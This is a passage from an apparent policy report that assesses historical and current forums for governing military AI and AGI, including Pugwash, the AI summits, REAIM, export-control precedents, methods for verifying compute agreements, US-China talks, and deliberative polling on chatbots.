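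Dong has stayed away since, and his absence in 2026 was the second in a row, according to Aaj News' *'Where is China' ask delegates at Asian defence forum* (2026). China sent military scholars instead. Ho (2026), in *The Shangri-La Dialogue at 23*, argues that China lost a chance to explain how it sees the region, and that American allies will probably respond by building up their arms in closer cooperation with Washington. If so, a country's absence from a forum can make its rivals more suspicious, which is a risk in any plan that depends on China attending.

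A 2026 panel on strategic stability, normally a discussion of nuclear weapons, spent most of its time on AI, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, warned that AI could make a battle too fast for humans to assess in time, and that people would then act irrationally and go to extremes. A Chinese general proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Dialogue produced no agreement on military AI. Officers from rival or wary states did describe the same danger there in public, which is a beginning, although they could have done so through the press.

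Some 2,000 people from 100 countries attended China's own forum, the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, in September 2026, and several defence officials there expressed fears about AI, according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*. The guests included a North Korean representative, Russian academics and a senior Pentagon official, although the Pentagon boycotted Halifax that same autumn. Governments choose forums based on whom they want to meet and what they think of the hosts, and shared democratic values do not guarantee attendance.

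### The Pugwash scientists

The best case for private meetings comes from the Pugwash conferences, which began during the Cold War. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with funding from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project, kept the conferences going for decades, and he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

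Participants spoke as individuals and the discussions were private, but the Soviet members needed official permission to travel and were expected to report back. Their lack of independence may have made them more useful, because an American who persuaded a Soviet academician had a fair chance of getting an argument to the Soviet leadership. Many of the Americans also advised their own government.

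The test-ban talks show that an idea from such a meeting could reach government negotiations. In the early 1960s the two governments disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested that each country accept sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, so that fewer inspections would be needed. The host country would not be able to alter the stations secretly.

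That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The idea's path from London to Khrushchev is as well documented as any forum's influence on policy. But the Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks stalled. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and therefore needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. The idea from London had reached the top of the Soviet government, but it did not settle the disagreement over inspections and is not in the treaty. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout probably did more to bring the treaty about.

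Views on missile defence changed more slowly. At a 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Most of their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced. As late as June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told American leaders that defence was moral and only attack was immoral. Yet five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was based on the argument Kosygin had rejected.

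The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives scientists much of the credit for the Soviet Union's acceptance of limits on missile defence. He traces how Soviet participants in Pugwash and a smaller study group that grew out of it took the argument home and repeated it to officials. This is plausible, and the years of repetition would explain why the change came slowly, but Soviet self-interest is a simpler explanation. By 1969 the United States had started building its own missile defence with better technology, while the system around Moscow was expensive and unreliable. A Soviet leader who had never heard of Pugwash could have concluded that a mutual limit was a good bargain. The scientists may have mattered most by giving Soviet officials a respectable theory to justify a limit that was already in their interest.

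The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a rough equivalent of Pugwash for AI. Since October 2023 they have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. No government appears to have adopted the list. The comparison with Pugwash is imperfect because the nuclear scientists had built weapons for governments, whereas many leading experts on frontier AI work for companies that would lose money if AI were limited.

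### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, when Britain invited 28 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. That was a diplomatic success, but the more lasting result was the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned there from Bengio. The report can fairly be credited to the summit, since nobody seems to have planned one before then.

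Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is weaker evidence of what the summit achieved. The government announced the institute there, but it grew out of a task force that ministers had set up months earlier. The United States announced its own institute the same week. The approaching summit may have led both governments to move faster or spend more, which was relatively easy because neither needed another country's consent.

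At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which dangers in their models they would consider intolerable, and to do so by the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so around the Paris summit. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is some of the best evidence that a voluntary summit can change behaviour. The change was modest, however, because each company chose its own limits and no outsider could enforce them.

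In Paris the hosts widened the subject to jobs, energy and access to AI. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Military AI was again a side issue, although a group of mostly European states issued a separate declaration on keeping weapons under human control.

The February 2026 meeting in New Delhi kept this emphasis on access and development, though some speakers discussed greater dangers. Digital Watch's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Responsible Governance* (2026) describes a panel on what AGI would mean for security, privacy and ethics. At another session, Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said it might occasionally be right to pause and test a system. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he also reported that 25 organisations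 in nine countries had described their safety practices under a code of conduct from the G7's talks on AI.

Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, warned that even an agreed rule can take a long time to work out. When Singapore began handling the Airbus A380, officials needed extensive research and tests to decide how far behind it other aircraft should stay to avoid its turbulence. Everyone wanted the same answer and nobody was hiding data, advantages that experts on AGI would not have.

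AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings alongside these events, found one summit a year too slow and now holds meetings every six months, alternating between the AI summit and the UN General Assembly. Its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, said in New Delhi that the next summit would be in Switzerland in 2027. Switzerland could suit a discussion between rivals, but the summits have so far become broader and less focused on catastrophe each time. The summits' organisers would have to reverse that trend to deal with AGI.

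### The summits on military AI

The REAIM summits deal directly with armed forces. The Netherlands hosted the first, in The Hague in February 2023, followed by South Korea in September 2024 and Spain in February 2026. Each has ended with a voluntary text:

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
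| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit | No | No |

The texts became more specific as support for them shrank. The first mostly invited states to keep talking. The third calls for clear chains of command, robust testing and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. It also lists loss of control and escalation among the risks that states should understand better, so discussing AGI would not be a complete departure for these summits.

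Detail may not be the only reason states stay away. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that several delegates blamed strain between Washington and Europe, which had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, also thought governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (ABC Color, 2026) lists Canada and Britain among the states that signed at the summit, but not Japan or Australia. Their absence is a surprise for advocates of a middle-power coalition, though both could still sign because the text remained open. Pakistan, Turkey and Morocco signed, so support did not simply split between democracies and other states either.

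Nobody has shown that any army changed how it tests or commands an AI system because of a REAIM text. The summits may have helped indirectly by getting defence ministries used to discussing the subject. South Korea and the Netherlands, the first two hosts, went on to sponsor the 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN's June 2026 exchange as adding a new forum. This is a reasonable achievement for a conference, although the result was more discussion.

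### The American declaration

The United States launched its own text at the 2023 summit in The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The promises are not legally binding. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

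Unlike most such texts, the declaration gained a follow-up process. Endorsing states met near Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups to exchange practical experience. This process depended on the American government's interest. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration, but there is no public sign that it has called another full meeting, and its refusal to sign in A Coruña suggests it has little interest in doing so. The declaration is probably dormant.

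The first version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy said that humans should keep control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The revised version of November 2023 omitted this. The Seoul blueprint of September 2024 included it, but China declined to endorse the blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

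The most important statement on military AI that the American and Chinese governments have made together came from a bilateral meeting. The summit in Seoul may have helped bring it about, but American officials had already been pressing China on the point directly, and Xi may have preferred to concede it to a president than to a room full of American allies. The statement was a single sentence with no means of verification, and it concerned something neither government was likely to want AI to do.

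### The Capitol forum on AGI

The September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol is the only one of these that was mainly about AGI and security. Two members of Congress, Democrats Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere for a discussion under the Chatham House Rule. The Federation of American Scientists then wrote up the discussion and drew its own policy options from it, which the participants do not necessarily endorse.

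The participants agreed on several points even though they defined AGI differently. One speaker defined it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a machine for deception that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third as a system that could automate automation. Most accepted that the government should prepare without waiting to settle when AGI would arrive. They were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", since private companies do most of the research and much of it is open and international. They also thought that competition between companies was driving the race more than any government strategy was.

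The most useful distinction that existing security forums have drawn for a future forum is between escalation over AI and escalation through AI. Escalation over AI happens when a state acts recklessly to get ahead of a rival or hold it back, for example by cutting off its supply of chips. Escalation through AI happens when AI already in use, such as in cyber operations, leads officials to misread an attack. An agreement to limit AI training might help with the first. Reducing the second risk requires hotlines and rules for today's armed forces, which governments could start on immediately.

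Besides defining advanced AI by its abilities, as participants had urged, the federation suggested that Washington could:

- build the government's own capacity to test models
- hold war games about misuse, loss of control and escalation
- give companies a secure way to report incidents without fear of unclear punishment
- create a central office for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center

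The remaining option, coordination with allies, includes consulting them before any major action that affects chip supply. This would be useful even without a new forum.

There is no public evidence that the meeting changed American policy. The White House's later Super Intelligence Force somewhat resembles the proposed central office, but officials had been hearing similar ideas from many people, and the Hugging Face attack had given them a much stronger reason to act. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, paid for the meeting, but the options are moderate enough that a sceptic about AGI could accept most of them.

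### What went with results

The meetings that produced results tended to give someone a specific task. Khrushchev could propose black boxes in a letter, and Meta could publish a framework by a set date. General appeals for responsible AI included no such task. It also helped when those responsible could act alone, as Britain could in setting up an institute.

Repeated meetings also seem to have mattered. Soviet scientists heard the argument against missile defence for years before their government accepted it, and companies at Seoul knew that they would face the same governments again in Paris. A single conference on AGI would offer neither the time for persuasion nor the expectation of meeting again. Privacy probably helped scientists and defence ministers speak frankly, although the company frameworks resulted more from public pressure. A forum might therefore do its technical work in private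 but publish the commitments that come out of it.

Above all, the important governments were usually already willing. The two Shangri-La meetings show this best, and the Cold War treaties fit the pattern. None of these forums clearly persuaded a great power to accept a limit that its leaders opposed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a conference would change President Trump's mind about slowing AI down. Preparatory work can still be useful, because leaders who change their minds, often after a fright, tend to turn to whatever proposal is ready.

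This evidence comes from a handful of cases, chosen partly because something happened afterwards. Organisers and participants wrote much of the record, and they have an interest in remembering their meetings as important. Forums also invite people who already have influence, so some of their guests would have shaped policy anyway. The record can also understate what forums achieved, since a private conversation that prevented a crisis might leave no trace.

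An AGI forum could collect better evidence of its effects for very little money. Before the first session, each delegation could give the organisers sealed answers to a few specific questions about its government's position, such as whether it would accept foreign inspectors in a datacentre. A year later, delegations could answer the same questions and explain what caused any changes. States that had not attended could also answer them, providing at least a crude comparison.

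## Whether an agreement among allies can grow to include rivals

Amodei's proposed coalition would start with democracies and ideally grow to include every country. Supporters expect a small group to agree quickly, then make membership so valuable, by offering access to chips and markets, that outsiders later accept its rules. Critics expect outsiders to build their own chips and institutions instead, leaving two hostile blocs. Partly for this reason, Ryan argues that every state should be allowed to help write the rules.

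The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that states unhappy with one body can set up others that undermine it, and that adversaries such as the United States and China are especially likely to do so. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a more immediate danger in a coalition's success. If the allies built up an overwhelming lead, China might conclude that it had to act soon, for example against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent.

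### Five precedents

| Agreement | Founders | Size | Did the main rivals join? | What was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949–94 | The United States and six west European allies | 17 at the end | No | Members' proposed exports |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union | 48 | Soviet Union at the start, China in 2004 | Nothing directly; it relies on international inspectors in buyers' countries |
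| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | The G7 countries | 35 | Russia in 1995; China has not | Nothing; each member polices its own exports |
| Ottawa landmine treaty, 1997 | 122 signatories, with middle powers in the lead | About 165 at its peak | The United States, Russia and China never did | Members' own annual reports |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of others | About 190 | Soviet Union at the start, China in 1992 | Nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons |

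COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest precedent for denying chips to China. Its members kept lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries unless all agreed. COCOM had no inspectors. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became known only because an employee of a trading company reported it.

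The Soviet Union could hardly have joined COCOM, whose purpose was to keep technology away from it. Russia did help found COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996, but by then the Soviet Union was gone and the new rules were looser. Members could no longer veto one another's sales. Admitting a rival can also make an agreement harder to update. Changes to Wassenaar's control lists require unanimous consent, and Russia has blocked many of them since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several members have responded by adopting controls on chipmaking and quantum technology outside the group.

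The missile regime is better evidence for Amodei's side. It grew from seven allies to 35 members. Under pressure from American sanctions, China promised in the 1990s to follow the regime's main guidelines. It applied to join in 2004, but the members doubted its export record and have never admitted it. Russia joined after the United States penalised its space agency for selling rocket technology to India, then offered Russia a share of the satellite-launch market and work on a space station. A chip coalition would combine penalties and rewards in roughly the same way. But Russia in the 1990s was short of money and wanted better relations with the West, and neither is true of China today.

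In the two nuclear agreements, the superpowers worked together from the beginning. Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb, and in 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the two governments met other exporters to tighten the rules on nuclear sales. China had denounced the treaty as discriminatory but joined 24 years after it opened for signature. Joining required little of China, because the treaty recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state and did not oblige it to admit inspectors.

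This is encouraging for an agreement to keep AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, because the United States and China would mainly be restricting other people. But a speed limit on frontier AI would restrict those two countries most, and neither nuclear agreement restricted its leading members to a comparable degree.

The landmine treaty shows how far states can get without the great powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has nearly stopped. But an agreement can also lose members when a threatening neighbour has not signed it. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty. All five border Russia, which has not signed.

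Five cases, most of them shaped by the Cold War, cannot settle the dispute, but they suggest that a group's purpose matters more than its initial size. A group formed to keep technology from a rival cannot sensibly admit that rival while the rivalry lasts, but rivals can belong from the start if the purpose is to prevent a danger both sides fear. Amodei's coalition would try to do both. Governments might do better to have allies run the chip controls and a separate body that includes China handle shared dangers. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to develop in much this way, with narrow groups for some tasks and universal bodies for others.

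### The biological weapons protocol

An agreement that includes rivals also needs a way to check whether they comply. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 they had a draft under which states would declare their relevant laboratories, receive visits and submit to investigations if another state suspected them of cheating. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss violations because vaccine and weapons plants can use the same equipment. They also argued that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American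 biodefence.

Both arguments would come up again with AI, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe already make them against ordinary arms control in that field. The main difference is that a weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building, while training a frontier model currently takes many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

### What inspectors could see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, gives the fullest account of how inspection might work. It covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work in known datacentres matched the operator's description, and that there was no undeclared work there or in hidden facilities.

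Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of finding out:

- security features inside the chips, which would log what the chips did
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The operator would declare its work, and a small computer cluster that both sides trusted would rerun parts of it to check the declaration. Power readings from the sensors would then indicate whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. A company could not easily hide a training run among ordinary customer requests, because the declared work would not account for all the power used.

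The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade them until engineers had done much more work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed verification very soon, provided they had the political will and the monitored countries took part.

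Research has since filled some of the gaps. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can reveal training disguised as the ordinary running of a model, usually within a day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a datacentre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need to trust the chips. This monitoring would supply raw evidence of how the operator used its computers, but someone would still have to decide whether that use was allowed.

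A treaty could also make cheating harder by restricting hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would let inspectors limit how fast chips communicate with each other. Large-scale training needs fast connections between many chips, so this limit would make the hardware poorly suited to training new models while still letting people use existing ones.

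Hidden datacentres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring power consumption. Both methods suit very large buildings. The proposals include no assessment of whether they would still work as violations required less computing and more people became able to commit them.

Research ideas would be the hardest thing for inspectors to track. A researcher who finds a much more efficient way to train models may need few chips to do it, and can take the method abroad in their head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including methods for finding covert projects, but it ranks them by informal judgement. Finished models are also hard to trace. Training one takes a lot of hardware, as enriching uranium does, but a stolen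 model can be copied, like a germ culture, and run on far less hardware.

Military use may be the least visible. An army could show inspectors a targeting system that requires an officer's approval, then remove that requirement an hour after they left.

### How far ahead a cheat could get

Inspectors need to catch only the important violations, before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn it into weapon parts in weeks. Nobody has an equally good estimate of how quickly inspectors would need to detect an AI violation, but a simple calculation shows what that time would depend on.

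Suppose that countries agree to slow down and one of them cheats, advancing s times as fast as the agreement allows. If the others take d months to notice and r months to respond, the cheat gains a lead of

(s − 1)(d + r)

measured in months of progress at the permitted pace. Let s be 4 and r be one month. A power meter that exposed the violation within a day would hold the lead to about three months. A hidden datacentre that went unnoticed for a year would produce a lead of 39 months. These numbers are invented, and the real lead could be larger if the cheat used its better AI to speed up its own research.

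Once inspectors can detect a violation in a day, nearly all the remaining delay comes from governments deciding how to respond. A forum could shorten that delay considerably by agreeing on the response in advance, and it could start this work without waiting for better sensors.

### How Beijing answered Amodei

Any such scheme needs China's consent, and Amodei's September essay did little to win it. Asked about the essay two days after it appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams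 Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

The most detailed Chinese response is *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report republished by People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found the essay contradictory because it asked for China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest in holding back Chinese companies whose open models compete with its own. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain policy importance and higher valuations by portraying their products as decisive for national security. But Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

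These outlets are state media and chose whom to quote, so their reports are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese experts think. None of the officials or experts they quoted ruled out a slowdown on equal terms, but none offered one. The same weekend, a senior Chinese security official wrote that certain nations were using their advantage in AI to hinder others. Each government evidently fears the other's lead, which gives them at least one subject to discuss.

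Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that Beijing would want to know what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Keeping safety talks separate from those restrictions, as the history suggests doing, would not answer that question unless China got something in return. China could get a role in writing the safety rules, or relief from some controls once inspectors had confirmed how it was using its chips.

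### What China proposes instead

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It says that people should keep AI under their control and that every country has an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back, and favours working through the UN. In 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an international public good and called for broadly agreed rules and standards, according to a party summary in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025). That July the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai.

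China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN arms conference in 2021, urging states to be prudent and not to use AI to seek military dominance. Like most such papers, it included no system of inspection.

Advocates of a universal forum can find much to like in China's proposals, and developing countries have good reason to welcome the offers of technology. But the proposals also serve China's interests. A rule against technological monopolies would condemn American chip controls without limiting China's armed forces, and an organisation in Shanghai might become one of the competing bodies that the Carnegie Endowment warns about. Both the American and Chinese plans allow their sponsors to start with friendly countries.

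### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have meanwhile been talking directly. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Biden and Xi reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima, which both governments included in their published accounts of the meeting.

Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, hold a regular dialogue on the technology, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump also told reporters that he still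 would not slow down American AI and did not want to share the technology.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

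After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a broader understanding on military AI. He said both leaders agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover far more than nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi says only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did put their names to a written declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge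 of AI military decisions* (2026).

The 2024 understanding is therefore narrower but firmer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in each strike but has little control over it. Defining the limits of the machine's role would be a good first task for any forum that included both countries.

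The autumn's diplomacy doesn't fit neatly with either side's argument. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so containment does not prevent all cooperation. Trump and Xi also reached agreement without preparatory work by a coalition of democracies. But they agreed only on steps that required little sacrifice from either of them, and a limit on frontier training would be a far more demanding test.

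### Does hostile language make cooperation harder?

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei's choice of words could itself be an obstacle to cooperation. In his letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he accepts that the export controls may be sound but objects to leading with the Chinese threat. He cites an unnamed study that found more public resistance to cooperation after negative descriptions of an adversary.

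The study is probably Ghosn and Bayram's *The cost of dehumanization* (2025), which closely matches his description. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but now supported it to defeat the terrorist group Islamic State. Some participants read that the senator had earlier called Iran's rulers a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and likened any agreement with them to one with the devil. Others read only that the senator had opposed cooperation under any circumstances. Ghosn and Bayram also varied the senator's party.

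The insults reduced support for cooperation. When the senator was a Republican, average support fell from 2.85 to 2.45 on a four-point scale, and the estimated chance that a participant would strongly support cooperation fell from 20 percent to 9 percent. When the senator was a Democrat, that chance fell by about 4 percentage points. Across all versions, 64 percent of participants still favoured working with Iran.

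This experiment is weak support for Falcucci's point. The comparison group also read about a senator firmly hostile to Iran, so the experiment measured the effect of adding dehumanising language to ordinary opposition. Amodei's remarks, which called China authoritarian and a Chinese lead a grave danger, are closer to what the comparison group read. The experiment also studied the American public rather than leaders, a limitation Falcucci acknowledges in the study he cites. Trump's warm reception of Xi suggests that leaders can change their tone quickly when they want to.

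An older experiment that Ghosn and Bayram mention is more relevant to a forum. Americans were more likely to endorse a disarmament plan, and to think it favoured their country, if they believed it came from Ronald Reagan rather than Mikhail Gorbachev. Chinese officials may react the same way to a finished text from a group of American allies, however reasonable it is. Allies could still prepare their positions together, but they would be wise to bring Beijing questions and options, and to write the first full draft jointly with China.

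## How well citizens deliberate on technical and secret questions

A citizens' convention on military AGI would work only if its members could learn a difficult subject, a government responded to them, and enough of the evidence was public. Experiments on AI chatbots suggest that members could learn the subject. Governments have a mixed record of acting on assemblies' recommendations, and hardly anyone has tried asking randomly selected citizens to deliberate on questions involving military secrets.

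### What people learned in Meta's forums

The best data come from the Community Forums that Meta has held with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022. The forums use deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then repeat the survey. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the process often shifts average opinions substantially. It can also reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic ones tied to people's identity. Military AGI is a complex policy question, but it could become a symbolic one if politicians treated support for a slowdown as disloyalty.

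At the October 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people, the control group, only answered the surveys. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report how many participants answered factual questions correctly before and after:

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
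|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a chatbot "hallucination"? | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| How do chatbots work? | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| What data do language models train on? | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |

Most groups learned something, but after a weekend of briefings nearly two-thirds of the Americans still could not pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work. These figures cover only participants, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. Members of a convention on AGI would need much longer than a weekend. The organisers should test them before the final vote and explain again whatever most of them had misunderstood.

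Deliberation had a limited measurable effect on participants' opinions. Chang and colleagues compared changes in opinion among participants with those in a control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 30, when chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States, it was significant for only four of the 36 proposals.

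The direction of the changes is more encouraging. Participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. The Brazilians moved furthest, by 1.1 points more than the control group on a scale from 0 to 10. Support rose in all three countries for using past conversations if users knew about it and could delete them. Participants evidently distinguished between uses with and without consent, and a convention would need to make similar distinctions about weapons.

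The polling firm interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested and 1,545 took part, or about 9 percent of those interviewed. Weighting can correct for differences in age, sex and education, but not for the participants' unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing AI. A convention on war might attract an even less typical group.

### Did they change their minds for good reasons?

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, therefore looked at whether deliberation changed the order of opinions. Take any two participants, one more favourable to a proposal than the other. If everybody simply drifts towards the average, the first will still be more favourable afterwards. If people reconsider individually, some pairs will swap places. The researchers used a statistic called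 Kendall's τ:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs that swapped)

On a typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group. About 34 in every 100 pairs therefore swapped places among people who had deliberated, compared with 31 among people who had not. The effect was small but appeared on 41 of 44 questions. Most of the reshuffling happened without deliberation, because people gave a different answer the second time.

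At the 2022 forum, on online harassment in virtual reality, disagreement among participants grew on 28 of 71 questions, so they did not just conform to the group. A convention on AGI might also end with clearer disagreement, and its organisers should be prepared to report it.

Goyal and colleagues studied what persuades people by using a language model to score 6,232 statements from a 2021 event on political and climate reform at 38 American colleges. Groups tended to move towards the side that speakers had supported, and this link was stronger when the speakers justified their views. Even people who had said nothing on a topic moved in the same direction. Whether an argument was new made no detectable difference.

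This is some evidence that participants respond to reasons, but the measure of justification was crude. It scored whether a speaker offered "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid but misleading story about a runaway drone would have scored well. Goyal and colleagues also warn that the study cannot show cause and effect, since people may have formed their opinions from the briefing and then argued for them. Nobody has yet shown that members of the public can reliably tell a good technical argument about AI from a bad one. Convention organisers could test this by giving a trial group a few claims that experts know to be false and seeing whether discussion exposed them.

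### The experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI

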